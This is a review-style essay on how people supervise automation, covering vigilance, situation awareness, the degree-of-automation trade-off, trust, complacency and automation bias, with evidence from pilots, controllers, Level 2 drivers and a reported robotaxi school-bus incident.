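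In *Vigilance Impossible* (2015), Stephen Casner and Jonathan Schooler observed airline pilots during routine monitoring and found no decline in performance over time. The pilots missed things because other tasks interrupted them or, when nothing did, because their minds wandered. They often saved their daydreaming for moments when it did no harm, but when no such moment came, they daydreamed anyway and missed things. Drivers have less opportunity to choose a safe moment, because a hazard can appear on the road at any time.

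Aviation also limits how long people work. In Britain, controllers must normally take at least 30 minutes of breaks for every two hours of operational duty. In the United States, a two-pilot airline crew may fly for eight or nine hours, depending on when their duty starts, and longer flights need extra pilots. These rules address fatigue more than vigilance. Most of the decline in detection came within an hour among Mackworth's volunteers and within 20 minutes among Greenlee's drivers, well before a British controller has to take a break. Private drivers of Level 2 cars generally have no legal limit on their driving time and nobody to hand over to.

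## Awareness of the situation when the automation is in control

Drivers can keep their eyes on the road without knowing what is about to happen there. That knowledge is part of situation awareness, which is usually defined as perceiving a situation, understanding it and foreseeing what will happen next. The definition comes from the engineer Mica Endsley, who calls the three parts levels 1 to 3. These are unrelated to the SAE levels of driving automation.

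*Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators* (Mutzenich, Durant and colleagues, 2021) applies the definition to driving. Perception covers, for example, where other vehicles and pedestrians are, understanding covers how close they are and how the weather affects safety, and foresight covers whether a collision is likely. A driver can perceive where people are without understanding why they are there. A driver may creep forward through a crowd that is blocking the road, but would wait if the same people were standing around an injured person.

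Drivers also take longer to understand the traffic around them than to see it. Mutzenich and colleagues cite an experiment by Lu and colleagues in which people watched video clips of a three-lane road. They needed 7 to 20 seconds to reproduce the positions of the other cars, and 20 seconds or more to judge the cars' relative speeds. A driver who looks back at the road within a second of a take-over request may therefore act well before knowing what the surrounding traffic is doing.

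### Crashing with eyes on the obstacle

*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) provides the clearest evidence that looking at the road is not enough. It reports three test-track experiments in Sweden, in two of which 76 drivers met an obstacle that the automation could not detect. *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) later timed each driver's actions from the videos.

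The car seemed to drive itself, but a safety driver in the back seat was there to control it. For 30 minutes, the car followed another car at up to 70 km/h without a mistake. The experimenters had told participants to supervise it continuously and warned them that it might not handle objects in the lane. Participants who looked away too long or too often got reminders.

Then the road passed over a crest, and a stationary obstacle, either a balloon car or a garbage bag, came into view about 11 seconds ahead. The car in front soon hid it again, then swerved out of the lane when the obstacle was about 60 metres away. The automation did not brake or give a warning.

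Of the 76 drivers, 21 hit the obstacle. All but one of the 76 had their eyes on the road throughout the last two seconds. A third of those who crashed had no hand on the wheel at impact, about half had not started to steer, and none had braked. Almost all of them (95%) said afterwards that they had expected the car to act.

Requiring drivers to keep their hands on the wheel made no evident difference to whether they crashed. Nine of the 30 drivers with this requirement crashed, compared with 12 of the 46 without it.

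The timings suggest that the drivers differed more in what they foresaw than in what they perceived. Those who reported high trust in the car's ability to handle the obstacle looked surprised at about the same moment as those who reported low trust, roughly 7.5 seconds before reaching it, but typically started to steer 0.8 seconds later, which is 16 metres at 70 km/h. Only high-trust drivers crashed, but the drivers rated their trust afterwards, so the crash may have influenced their answers.

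Pipkorn and colleagues explain the delay by how an approaching object grows in the driver's view. For an object of width w at distance s, approached at speed v, the visual angle grows at a rate of about

w·v / s²

If we assume that the object is 1.8 metres wide and the car is travelling at 70 km/h, the angle the object takes up in the driver's view grows by about 0.6 degrees a second at 60 metres and 5 degrees a second at 20 metres, when only a second is left before impact. In their account, a driver who expects to have to brake acts on the weak early signal, while one who expects the car to brake waits longer and realises too late that it isn't braking.

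Watching the road earlier in the drive still mattered. About 70% of the drivers who crashed had paid little visual attention to the road ahead in the preceding half hour. All 76 drivers in the two experiments were using automation, so the results can't show how many would have hit the same obstacle while driving manually.

### The out-of-the-loop argument

Researchers describe people who have lost track of an automated task as "out of the loop". Pipkorn and colleagues use Merat and colleagues' definitions, in which a driver in the loop physically controls the car and monitors the situation. A driver on the loop only monitors the situation, as a Level 2 driver should. A driver out of the loop is not monitoring it, but may still have both hands on the wheel. Merat and colleagues treat these states as points on a continuous scale.

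The usual argument that automation makes people worse at intervening has three premises:

1. The more work the automation does, the less information the operator processes.
2. Operators who process less information are less aware of the situation.
3. Operators who are less aware intervene later or less well.

Any of these could be false. A pilot who no longer has to hold a course might use the spare attention to study the instruments and end up knowing more. A driver might know less about the traffic but still brake in time because the obstacle is obvious.

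### Early experiments with pilots

Researchers in the 1970s compared how quickly people noticed a failure when they were controlling a system and when they were only watching it. Gawron (2019), in *Is Something Wrong?*, reviews these experiments, which gave opposite results.

Ephrath and Curry had 15 professional pilots land a simulated aircraft with no outside view. The pilots controlled the sideways guidance, the up-and-down guidance, both, or neither by hand, and the autopilot controlled the rest. In some landings, one of the two failed. Pilots took longer to notice a failure in guidance they were controlling by hand, and they missed some of these failures. They never missed a failure in guidance the autopilot was controlling.

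In an experiment by Kessel and Wickens, participants either steered a marker to follow a moving target or watched an automatic system do it, and pulled a trigger when they noticed that the marker had begun to respond differently. They noticed sooner and more accurately when they were steering. Kessel and Wickens thought that people could feel the change through the joystick, but detection did not get worse with a joystick that had no resistance. Steering also had an advantage in their later experiments.

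William Rouse proposed in 1981 that both results could be right. Controlling a system helps people notice a failure if it gives them useful clues and leaves them enough attention to use them. Otherwise, it takes attention away from monitoring. Following a marker is simple, and any change in its response shows up at once as an error. Landing without an outside view takes so much attention that pilots may have little left for spotting faults. Gawron finds this explanation plausible, but neither team designed its experiments to test it.

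In a later study by Parasuraman and colleagues, people doing several flight tasks at once detected 70% of engine malfunctions when they did the engine task by hand, but fewer than 40% when it was automated. Rouse's reasoning suggests that doing several tasks at once should have favoured automation.

Rouse's proposal may also explain why keeping hands on the wheel did not help in Victor and colleagues' experiments. Drivers cannot feel through the wheel that a stationary car is ahead, but they might feel the automation steering wrongly. Pipkorn and colleagues cite a study by Llaneras and colleagues in which drivers dealt better with a drift out of the lane if the system made them hold the wheel after they ignored reminders.

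How obvious a failure is can matter more than whether the person or the automation is in control. In a 1968 simulator study by Vreuls and colleagues, pilots missed 39 of 216 failures in which the autopilot stopped controlling the aircraft, but only 5 of 216 in which it made the aircraft drift. When Beringer and Harris tested 24 pilots in 1997, the pilots responded to a sudden uncommanded roll within 1 to 5 seconds, but took between 13 seconds and more than 4 minutes to respond to an attitude indicator that slowly drifted from the true reading. Noticing that a car is not braking is more like noticing that an autopilot has stopped controlling the aircraft, because nothing changes at the moment of failure.

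### What people take in when they only watch

Vasta and Biondi found that drivers look away from the road more during Level 2 driving, which supports the premise that they process less information. Drivers who keep watching the road also watch it differently. *Drivers use active gaze to monitor waypoints during automated driving* compares where people look while steering and while being driven along the same kind of road. During automated driving, they looked farther ahead and followed each point on the road for a shorter time. One explanation is that people who are not steering can't predict the car's path as well and have to check it more often. If so, they are seeking more information to replace what steering provided.

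Wickens and Kessel found a similar shift when they added a second task to their tracking experiment. Mental arithmetic made people worse at noticing failures only while watching, and a second tracking task made them worse only while steering. They concluded that automation moves work from the hands to perception and thinking, and doesn't necessarily reduce it. The premise is therefore too simple, since monitoring can demand a lot of processing.

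The evidence that passive processing harms awareness begins with a 1995 experiment by Endsley and Esin Kiris. Participants made navigation decisions with help from a computer adviser, ranging from no help to full automation, and then the adviser failed. People who had relied on full automation took longer to make decisions on their own. They had perceived the basic facts as well as people who worked manually, but were worse at understanding what the facts meant. Endsley and Kiris attributed this to the change from making decisions to watching the computer make them, and found a smaller loss when people still made part of the decision.

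Kerstholt and Passenier's experiment, in which 30 maritime students dealt with faults in a ship's systems, supports this explanation. One form of support required students to enter readings from the affected system before it gave a diagnosis, and the other diagnosed the fault automatically. Students with the automatic version took more wrong actions. After the experimenters removed the support, those who had entered readings also worked through problems more systematically. Since both forms of support gave the same advice, entering the readings probably made the difference.

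### Higher trees fall harder

The degree of automation is how much of the work the machine does across four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A display that highlights pedestrians at night gathers information, and a collision warning analyses it. A Level 2 system also chooses how to steer and brake, then steers and brakes.

Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and two colleagues asked in 2014 what happens as the degree rises. They combined 18 experiments, each of which compared at least two degrees of automation on the same task. Most reports did not give effect sizes, so they ranked the designs within each experiment from least to most automated, and separately by results. They then compared the two rankings with Kendall's tau, which takes each pair of designs and checks whether both rankings put them in the same order:

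τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Three designs make three pairs. If two pairs agree and one disagrees, τ = (2 − 1)/3 = 0.33. The basic formula needs adjusting for ties, which were common because Onnasch and colleagues treated any difference that was not statistically significant as a tie.

| Outcome | Experiments | Average τ with the degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
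| Performance while the automation works | 16 | 0.51 |
| Performance after it fails | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, operators' own ratings | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation was associated with better routine performance and somewhat lower workload, but also with worse awareness and worse performance when people returned to manual control. Wickens and his colleagues call this the lumberjack effect, after the saying that taller trees fall harder.

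The gain in routine work is the best supported of the four results. Performance after a failure got worse in five of the nine experiments that measured it. The results for awareness were about as mixed, with a loss in five experiments, no effect in four and an improvement in two. Tau also doesn't measure the size of an effect, so a designer can't use these figures to estimate how many seconds or errors an extra degree of automation adds.

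Another weakness of the awareness result is that Onnasch and colleagues counted some failures to intervene, such as not responding when the automation missed a problem, as signs of poor awareness. These errors can't provide independent evidence that poor awareness causes bad interventions.

Onnasch and colleagues found the sharpest trade-off where automation went from analysing information to choosing actions. Among the six experiments that crossed this boundary, τ was 0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a failure. The second figure is not decisive, because only two of the six experiments appear to have measured performance after a failure. If the boundary is real, Level 2 systems are well past it, since they choose and carry out nearly every action until the driver steps in.

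### The objection from nuclear control rooms

Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who have studied operators in realistic simulators for some twenty years, doubt that any of this applies to professionals. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, they point out that only four of the 18 experiments used people other than students, and one of those four tested military staff on a task outside their expertise. Together, the four experiments show little sign of the trade-off.

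Their point about students is sound, but the four experiments are not much evidence against the effect either. Only one, with air traffic controllers, measured performance after a failure, and it found no relationship between the degree of automation and that or any other outcome. The experiment with airline pilots measured only routine performance, which improved with more automation.

Jamieson and Skraaning then reported their own test in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019). Licensed crews in a full nuclear power plant simulator carried out procedures by hand or with a computer system at three degrees of automation. The crews' awareness of the situation rose with the degree of automation, although it had been predicted to fall. Their workload and their handling of failures did not change measurably.

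Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that this experiment did not test their claim. Their main objection was that a valve in the simulated plant would fail to close while the computer system guiding the crew kept working. The lumberjack effect is about failures of the automation itself, such as a system that suggests a wrong step. Better automation might well help a crew deal with a stuck valve.

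Wickens and colleagues also objected to the measure of awareness. Operators had to judge how important various plant readings were at a given moment, but an operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. With eight crews in each condition, the experiment may also have been too small to detect worse performance. It did not measure routine performance, so it could not show a trade-off. The operators' own ratings did show more out-of-the-loop problems with more automation, and Wickens and colleagues thought these ratings deserved more weight.

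The objection about the valve is the strongest of these because it would still apply to a much larger experiment. But it defends the claim only by narrowing it. In their reply, *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning maintained that designers of complex systems should not rely on the effect. Wickens and colleagues themselves call its application to real work an open question.

The dispute has since moved to what counts as an automation failure. *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024) uses three aviation safety events to argue against too narrow a definition. Endsley (2024) sides with Wickens and attributes the nuclear result to conceptual errors and flaws in the method. Neither side has produced the experiment that could settle the matter, which would test trained professionals with several degrees of automation and include a failure of the automation itself.

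The definition also matters on the road. In Victor and colleagues' experiments, the car reached a limit that the experimenters had explained beforehand, rather than malfunctioning. For the driver, the result was the same as a failure, because the car kept going towards the obstacle. A definition that left such events out would exclude much of what Level 2 drivers have to watch for.

Private drivers also resemble the students in most of the 18 experiments more than they resemble licensed reactor crews, because they have little or no training with the system and work alone. The lumberjack effect may therefore predict what happens in a car better than what happens in a control room or an airliner, but this is an inference from who took part in the experiments and has not been tested.

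Another problem is that airliner automation can't be ranked on a single scale, because pilots switch the autopilot, automatic throttle and other functions on and off separately. A flight with automatic throttle and manual steering, for example, is neither more nor less automated than one with manual throttle and automatic steering. Jamieson and Skraaning quote a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration that says several airlines dropped the strict levels of automation they had defined for their pilots for this reason.

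### Does better awareness lead to better interventions?

Researchers also disagree about how strongly awareness is related to performance. *Human factors and ergonomics a vital profession for today and the future* (2025) cites Endsley's 2021 meta-analysis of 243 studies. In 89% of the studies that measured awareness objectively, it predicted performance, with an average correlation of 0.46. Awareness would then account for about 21% of the variation in performance, which is a lot for a single psychological measure. But Bakdash and colleagues concluded in 2020 and 2022 that awareness and performance are only weakly related.

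Part of the disagreement is about which measures to compare. Endsley's defenders object that Bakdash and colleagues didn't consider which kinds of awareness should help with which kinds of performance. For example, knowing the speed limit shouldn't help a driver avoid a stalled car. The objection is reasonable, but researchers who choose the relevant pairs after seeing the results could pick the ones that happen to correlate. Even a true correlation of 0.46 wouldn't prove that awareness causes good performance, because skilled people may be better at both.

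Driving experiments suggest that drivers' perception recovers quickly and is seldom the whole problem. Louw (2016) had 75 drivers use Level 2 automation in a simulator, and took them out of the loop to different extents by hiding the road in fog or giving them another task. When the drivers had to attend to a developing event, the groups at first looked in different places, but this difference disappeared within a second. The groups did not differ in how often they crashed, though with about 15 drivers in each, the experiment could have detected only a large difference.

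*Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* found no consistent difference in how soon drivers first looked at a hazard with and without the automation. But drivers using the automation acted later in all three events that required a response, and came closer to a collision. Most manual drivers acted in anticipation of the hazard. As in Victor and colleagues' experiments, the automation seems to have affected what drivers did about a hazard more than whether they saw it.

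Helping people stay aware doesn't necessarily improve safety. In a small experiment in Kim's *Enhancement of Air Traffic Controller's Task Engagement for Smooth Transition*, eight people monitored automated air traffic control and answered questions about the traffic. The questions reduced the peak in workload after the automation failed but did not clearly improve safety.

The third premise therefore holds better if awareness includes expecting to have to act. Drivers can know that an obstacle is ahead and still wrongly expect the car to stop for it. Measures that cover only the positions and speeds of other vehicles will not detect that mistake.

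### Joining a scene from a distance

Remote operators have to build their awareness from poorer sensory information than a driver in the car gets. They don't feel the car brake or tilt, and they hear little or nothing of the street. Mutzenich and colleagues write that a forward camera also weakens the cues people use to judge depth, such as the way near objects shift more than distant ones when the viewer moves. But the car's sensors can show remote staff things a driver would overlook or couldn't see, and other cars in the fleet can share information about what they have encountered.

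Remote assistants may find it harder to make up for not having seen earlier events than for missing sensory information. Endsley describes awareness as something people build up over the course of a task, but a remote assistant who answers a request "drops in", as Mutzenich and colleagues put it, without having seen what led up to it. A driver who watched a delivery van pull up a minute ago knows why it is blocking the lane, while an assistant who sees only a stationary van has to work out whether it is parked, broken down or waiting in a queue.

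Telling the operator what has gone wrong can save much of this time. Mutzenich and colleagues cite field trials by Scholtz and colleagues with semi-autonomous vehicles on rough ground. Operators needed about 29 seconds to understand the situation when the vehicle sent a message that its planned route had failed, but 162 seconds when it sent a request for help without a reason. These times may not apply to today's robotaxis, which drive on city streets and send more specific requests. But a difference this large would affect how many assistants a large fleet needs. If 3,000 cars each sent one request an hour, understanding the situation alone would occupy an average of 24 assistants at 29 seconds a request, and 135 at 162 seconds.

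Remote drivers also see a picture that is always slightly out of date. Mutzenich and colleagues cite an industry figure of 50 milliseconds as the longest useful delay, in which a car at 50 km/h travels 0.7 metres. The delay matters much less to a remote assistant advising a stationary car.

There is still little direct evidence on what people understand from such video. In *Situation Awareness in Remote Operators of Autonomous Vehicles* (2021), Mutzenich, Durant and colleagues had ten people watch clips of driving scenes and describe in their own words what was happening and what might happen next. Such descriptions can reveal details that a fixed list of questions would miss, but ten people are too few to estimate how often remote staff misjudge a scene.

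### A wrong answer about a school bus

The NTSB's preliminary report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes one such misjudgement in Austin, Texas, on the morning of 12 January 2026. A school bus had stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way stopped for it, as the law requires.

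Three other vehicles then passed the bus. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth vehicle went by, and an agent in Michigan answered "No". The car drove on past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Another vehicle followed it, and nobody was hurt.

The question was about something visible in the scene, so the agent may have misperceived it, perhaps because of a poor view of the lights or a rushed answer. The agent may also have taken the passing traffic as a sign that the bus was not stopping anyone. The preliminary report does not establish which explanation is correct, and the NTSB had not yet determined a probable cause. Five other vehicles passed the same bus, so the case is not evidence that remote staff judge such scenes worse than drivers at the scene. However, the agent's answer did reverse the car's initially correct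 response.

Remote assistance does not explain the whole pattern. Austin's school district reported that Waymo cars passed stopped buses multiple times that school year, and in December 2025 Waymo began a recall to update the software of 3,067 cars. In November 2026, the US road safety agency was still investigating whether the recall had worked (Chen, 2026, *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*).

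## Trust, reliance and complacency

In Victor and colleagues' experiments, drivers watched an obstacle come closer and waited for the car to brake. Two common explanations for such waiting are too much trust in the automation and complacency. These are different, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the other.

### Attitudes and actions

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, define trust as an attitude, the expectation that a machine will help you reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and you have something to lose. Reliance is the act of leaving work to the automation. In their account, beliefs about the automation shape trust, trust shapes the intention to rely on it, and the intention leads to reliance if circumstances allow. An operator who trusts a system may still not use it if there is no time to switch it on or if setting it up takes more effort than it saves.

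Calibration is the match between a person's trust and what the automation can do. Overtrust is trust that exceeds the system's capabilities, and distrust is trust that falls short of them. In a case of overtrust, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* relied on a navigation system that had malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for at least a day before it ran aground. In a case of distrust, operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers and lost the benefits of automation.

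Trust can be right on average and still be poorly calibrated. Suppose a Level 2 system copes with nearly every stretch of open motorway but often fails in roadworks. A driver who trusts it moderately everywhere trusts it too little on the open road and too much in roadworks. Lee and See call this poor resolution, meaning that large differences in capability produce only small differences in trust.

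Complacency means checking the automation less than its reliability warrants. Whether an operator is complacent depends on how often they check and how often the automation fails, not on how they feel about it. The invented cases below show how trust, reliance and complacency can occur separately.

| Case | Trust | Reliance | Complacent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A driver trusts the system but leaves it off on short trips | Well calibrated | Low | No |
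| An overloaded controller doubts a conflict detector, but needs its help and checks it when possible | Low | High | No |
| A driver thinks the car never fails, but watches the road because a camera enforces it | Too high | High | No |
| A driver knows the car can miss stopped lorries, but reads messages anyway | Well calibrated | High | Yes |

How much people trust automation often differs from how much they rely on it. *The Relationship of Trust and Dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024) reviewed studies that measured both and found a low average correlation between them across people. Making the automation more reliable also raised trust ratings about twice as fast as it raised dependence. *Trust, risk perception, and intention to use autonomous vehicles* (Naiseh, Clark and colleagues, 2024) likewise warns that reliance does not always follow the level of trust. Trust questionnaires are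 therefore a poor substitute for observing what operators do.

### Missed failures in the laboratory

The best-known experiments on complacency began with Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh in 1993. Their participants manually kept a simulated aircraft on target and managed its fuel, while an automated system monitored the engine gauges and corrected malfunctions. Participants had to step in when the automation missed a malfunction. The automation's reliability stayed constant for some participants and alternated between high and low for others.

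When the automation's reliability stayed constant, people detected about a third of its failures, compared with about 82% when its reliability varied. The difference emerged after about 20 minutes. In a second experiment, participants only had to watch the gauges, and they detected nearly all the failures whether or not the reliability varied. The failures were therefore easy enough to see, and people in the first experiment seem to have missed them because they were attending to their other tasks.

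Failures in these experiments were much more common than in real aircraft or cars. Molloy and Parasuraman therefore ran another experiment, published in 1996, in which the automation failed only once in half an hour. This is closer to the situation of a driver whose car has worked well all morning. Among people doing several tasks at once, fewer noticed the failure if it came in the last ten minutes than if it came in the first ten. But each participant had only one failure to notice, so an experiment of this kind needs many people to estimate a detection rate precisely.

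Parasuraman and Manzey, in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), reviewed the later research and concluded that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention. They found it in both novices and experts. A Level 2 driver does not steer or manage fuel by hand, so the competing task is more likely to be using a phone.

### Is it a mistake not to check?

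The psychologist Neville Moray objected to the way researchers inferred complacency from missed failures. *Complacency*, an article by the aviation safety consultancy Aerossurance, quotes a 2000 paper in which Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argue that calling operators complacent blames them for what may be poor system design. They reason that attention is limited, so an operator who looks at the automation has to look away from something else. The best rate of checking depends on how often the automation fails, how much attention a check takes from other tasks and how serious a miss would be, and someone who checks at that rate can still miss failures.

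In a hypothetical case, each failure is visible for 20 seconds before it does harm, and any check in that time catches it. Each check takes attention away from other work worth 1 cent. To catch every failure, the operator has to check every 20 seconds. That is 180 checks an hour, at a cost of €1.80.

| Time between failures | Cost of a miss | Hourly cost of never checking | Hourly cost of checking every 20 s | Cheaper policy |
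|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | €10 | €10 | €1.80 | Check |
| 10 hours | €10 | €1 | €1.80 | Don't check |
| 10 hours | €1,000 | €100 | €1.80 | Check |
| 10,000 hours | €10,000 | €1 | €1.80 | Don't check |
| 10,000 hours | €1,000,000 | €100 | €1.80 | Check |

In general, a check is worthwhile if

failure rate × time the failure is visible × cost of a miss > cost of a check

Checking half as often would cost half as much and catch half the failures, so under these assumptions it is never cheaper than both full checking and no checking. With a failure every 10 hours and a cost of €10 per miss, the best policy is never to check. An operator who follows it will miss every failure and would seem complacent to anyone who saw only the misses.

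To show complacency, an experimenter has to measure how often people check and compare that with the best rate. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh counted detections instead. Bagheri and Jamieson tried the comparison in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*. They calculated the best way to divide attention in a similar flight simulation and applied the result to data from an earlier experiment. According to their model, the best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was. The best strategy can also stay the same in the table, where a miss that costs €1,000 would justify checking every 20 seconds whether failures came every hour or every 10 hours.

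The results don't fully support either optimal sampling or complacency. People with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than the others, which counts against optimal sampling. But they became more efficient over time, possibly because they were learning how to divide their attention. Complacency should have made them less efficient as they got used to the automation.

Moray's objection does much less to excuse a Level 2 driver who is using a phone. Suppose the car makes a dangerous mistake once every 20 hours, the mistake is visible for 5 seconds, and one in ten unnoticed mistakes causes a crash that costs €50,000. An unnoticed mistake then costs €5,000 on average, so each glance at the road saves an average of about 35 cents. If the glance takes 2 seconds from something the driver values at €20 an hour, it costs about 1 cent. Glancing would stop being worthwhile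 only if the mistakes were rarer than about one every 625 hours.

Drivers can hardly learn from their own experience that mistakes are as rare as one every 625 hours. After 100 hours without a mistake, a driver can be 95% confident only that they happen less than once every 33 hours. Ruling out the 625-hour rate with the same confidence would take nearly 1,900 hours without a mistake, and a software update could change the rate in the meantime. Drivers may also ignore part of the harm from a mistake they fail to catch, because some of it falls on other people.

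### Pilots and automation bias

Complacency concerns failures that the automation doesn't report, but operators can also err by acting on a false report. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues separate the two problems by whether the automation first fails by giving no advice or by giving wrong advice, and call the effect of wrong advice "automation bias". Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, who did much of the early work on automation bias, use the term more broadly. They include both errors of omission, in which people miss a problem because no machine points it out, and errors of commission, in which people follow a machine's advice despite evidence that it is wrong.

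In a 1998 study, Mosier, Skitka and two colleagues had 25 airline pilots fly a simulator in which the automation sometimes failed. The pilots missed roughly half of the failures that triggered no alert, such as an altitude change that the system did not carry out correctly. Every pilot who received a false warning of an engine fire shut down the engine, even though the other engine instruments showed normal readings. Many later remembered other signs of fire that had not been there.

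Acting on a fire warning without waiting for proof can be sensible, since a real fire is dangerous and false warnings are rare. But the pilots had the instruments in front of them, and in a questionnaire they had said that a warning message alone would not justify a shutdown. The false memories also suggest that at least some of them came to believe the evidence was there, rather than knowingly acting on incomplete evidence.

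Skitka, Mosier and a colleague found in 1999 that students with an automated aid noticed 59% of the events that the aid failed to report, while students without an aid noticed 97% of the same events. The students with the aid had partly stopped checking for themselves, as with the engine gauges. This does not mean that people were better off without the aid, since it was right most of the time.

### Raising and lowering drivers' trust

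Victor and colleagues asked drivers about their trust only after they had met the obstacle, when the outcome could have affected their answers. Moritz Körber, Eva Baseler and Klaus Bengler avoided this problem in *Introduction Matters* (2018) by manipulating trust beforehand. They gave half of their 40 participants an introduction designed to raise their trust and the other half one designed to lower it. Both groups then took a 17-minute motorway drive in a simulated Level 3 car with the same automation.

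Once during the drive, people had to take over to avoid a collision. Those given the trust-raising introduction took over 1.15 seconds later on average, and their minimum time to collision was 0.93 seconds shorter. Six of them hit the obstacle, while nobody in the other group did. The delay is close to the 1.33 seconds Zhang and colleagues found for handheld devices, although the 1.15-second figure comes from a single small experiment.

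This is good evidence that what people hear about a car affects how they supervise it. It is weaker evidence about trust itself, because drivers also learn what can go wrong from an introduction that lowers trust, and that knowledge may have prepared them for the failure. The experiment also provides little evidence about the downsides of low trust. These would appear over many hours in which the automation works, when wary drivers might intervene unnecessarily or leave a helpful system off.

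The drivers who reported more trust also spent less time looking at the road and the instruments, and more time on a non-driving task. *Eye-Tracking Characteristics* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2024) cites Gold and colleagues, who similarly found that people with higher trust monitored the automation less often. It also cites Hergeth and colleagues, who recommend gaze as a more direct measure of trust than other behaviour.

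It would be circular to infer trust from how rarely people look at the road and then use the same glances as evidence that trust makes people look away. Researchers need a separate measure of trust, such as ratings taken during the drive. Wang and colleagues trained software to recognise overtrust and distrust from eye movements, using repeated trust ratings as the standard. A car that could do this might warn drivers before a failure, but the software was based on only ten people, who were judging alarms on a screen.

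More trust can also help drivers respond. In a simulator study by Taylor, Wang and Jeon (2023), *Reliable and transparent in-vehicle agents lead to higher behavioral trust*, 30 people rode in a Level 3 car with a talking robot that explained events and asked them to take over. The robot was always accurate for half of the participants, while a third of the information it gave the others was wrong. People with the accurate robot took over sooner, and with one of the two styles of explanation they also complied with more of its requests. The compliance result rests on very few cases, since participants ignored only 9 of 240 requests.

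When drivers had more reason to trust the car, they took over later in Körber's study but sooner in Taylor and colleagues' study. The results are compatible because the studies involved different kinds of trust. A driver who trusts the car to steer has less reason to watch the road, while one who trusts its take-over requests has more reason to act on them immediately. A single rating of "trust in the car" doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of trust.

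### What Level 2 drivers say they do

In 2022, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety surveyed about 600 regular users of three Level 2 systems. It found that 53% of General Motors Super Cruise users, 42% of Tesla Autopilot users and 12% of Nissan ProPILOT Assist users said they were comfortable treating their vehicle as self-driving. The differences may come from the systems' design, how companies advertise them, or who buys the cars.

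The results of a European-led survey are more reassuring. In *Perceived safety and trust in SAE Level 2 partially automated cars*, Nordhoff, Stapel and colleagues (2021) analysed 1,137 responses, of which about 600 to 650 covered trust and monitoring. Of these drivers, 89% trusted their car to keep its speed and distance, and 88% said they monitored its performance most of the time. Only 1% said they rarely watched the road, and another 1% said they slept during automated driving. But drivers also said they texted, made phone calls and ate more than when driving manually.

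Fewer drivers (72%) trusted the car to stay centred in its lane. Drivers evidently trust some of a system's functions more than others, as good calibration requires, but the survey can't show whether they trust each one the right amount.

The two surveys don't necessarily conflict, because someone can be comfortable treating a car as self-driving and still watch it most of the time, even if they sometimes take a long look at a phone. Nordhoff and colleagues also recruited through Tesla owners' clubs, online car forums and Toyota's European staff, so their respondents probably knew more about automation than the average driver. Both surveys rely on self-reports. Vasta and Biondi's pooled studies are better evidence on monitoring because they measured where drivers looked. They found that drivers look away from the road more at Level 2.

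### Air traffic experiments with conflicting results

If trust makes people supervise less well, an operator might do worse whenever their own trust rises. Natalie Griffiths and colleagues at the University of Western Australia tested this with simulated air traffic control. In their first experiment, *Return-to-Manual Performance can be Predicted Before Automation Fails* (2022), automation detected and resolved conflicts between aircraft, and participants had to step in when it missed one. Participants also rated their workload, fatigue and trust at intervals.

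People with average or high trust responded more slowly after their trust rose above their own usual level. Among those with high trust, each additional point of trust slowed responses by 9.79 seconds. People who were generally less tired than the other participants responded faster when their fatigue rose. Workload had no effect.

Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) then ran a larger version with 204 students, reported in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*. Half used the same kind of automation as before, which resolved a conflict by directing one aircraft to climb 1,000 feet. The other half used a lower degree of automation, which highlighted pairs of aircraft at the same altitude on converging paths. These participants had to judge whether the aircraft would come too close, and move one if so.

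Each student worked through three half-hour scenarios, with a median of eight aircraft in the sector at once. The automation handled 24 of the 30 conflicts correctly, making it 80% reliable. The simulation paused every three minutes for students to rate their workload, fatigue, trust and engagement from 1 to 10. Griffiths and colleagues compared each student's last two ratings before each failure with that student's average.

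Students with the higher degree of automation took 12.1 seconds longer to resolve conflicts that the automation missed (d = 0.46), but they did not miss significantly more of these conflicts. An aircraft at 510 knots covers about 3.2 kilometres in 12.1 seconds, a third of the minimum separation in the simulation. The delay is the study's best-supported result because the researchers assigned students to the two kinds of automation at random.

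The ratings predicted whether students caught a missed conflict, but not how fast. The table shows effects as changes in odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The last column assumes that a student normally catches 80% of the conflicts, or odds of 4 to 1.

| One-point rise above the student's own average | Change in the odds of catching the conflict | Chance of catching it, starting from 80% |
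|---|---|---|
| Workload | Divided by 1.75 | 70% |
| Fatigue | Divided by 1.40 | 74% |
| Trust | Multiplied by 1.36 | 84% |

Higher trust therefore came before better performance, the opposite of the 2022 result. When Griffiths and colleagues looked only at students with the higher degree of automation, the closest match to the first experiment, trust had no significant effect. The 2022 result on fatigue also didn't replicate, and workload mattered this time, though it hadn't in 2022. Griffiths and colleagues note that the 2025 students reported more fatigue and workload, perhaps partly because they had first done an hour of manual conflict detection.

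The benefit of trust was significant only for students with the lower degree of automation, whose odds rose by a factor of 1.54 per point. This difference between the two groups may be due to chance, because a statistical model that allowed the effects to differ between them did not predict performance better than one that assumed the effects were the same.

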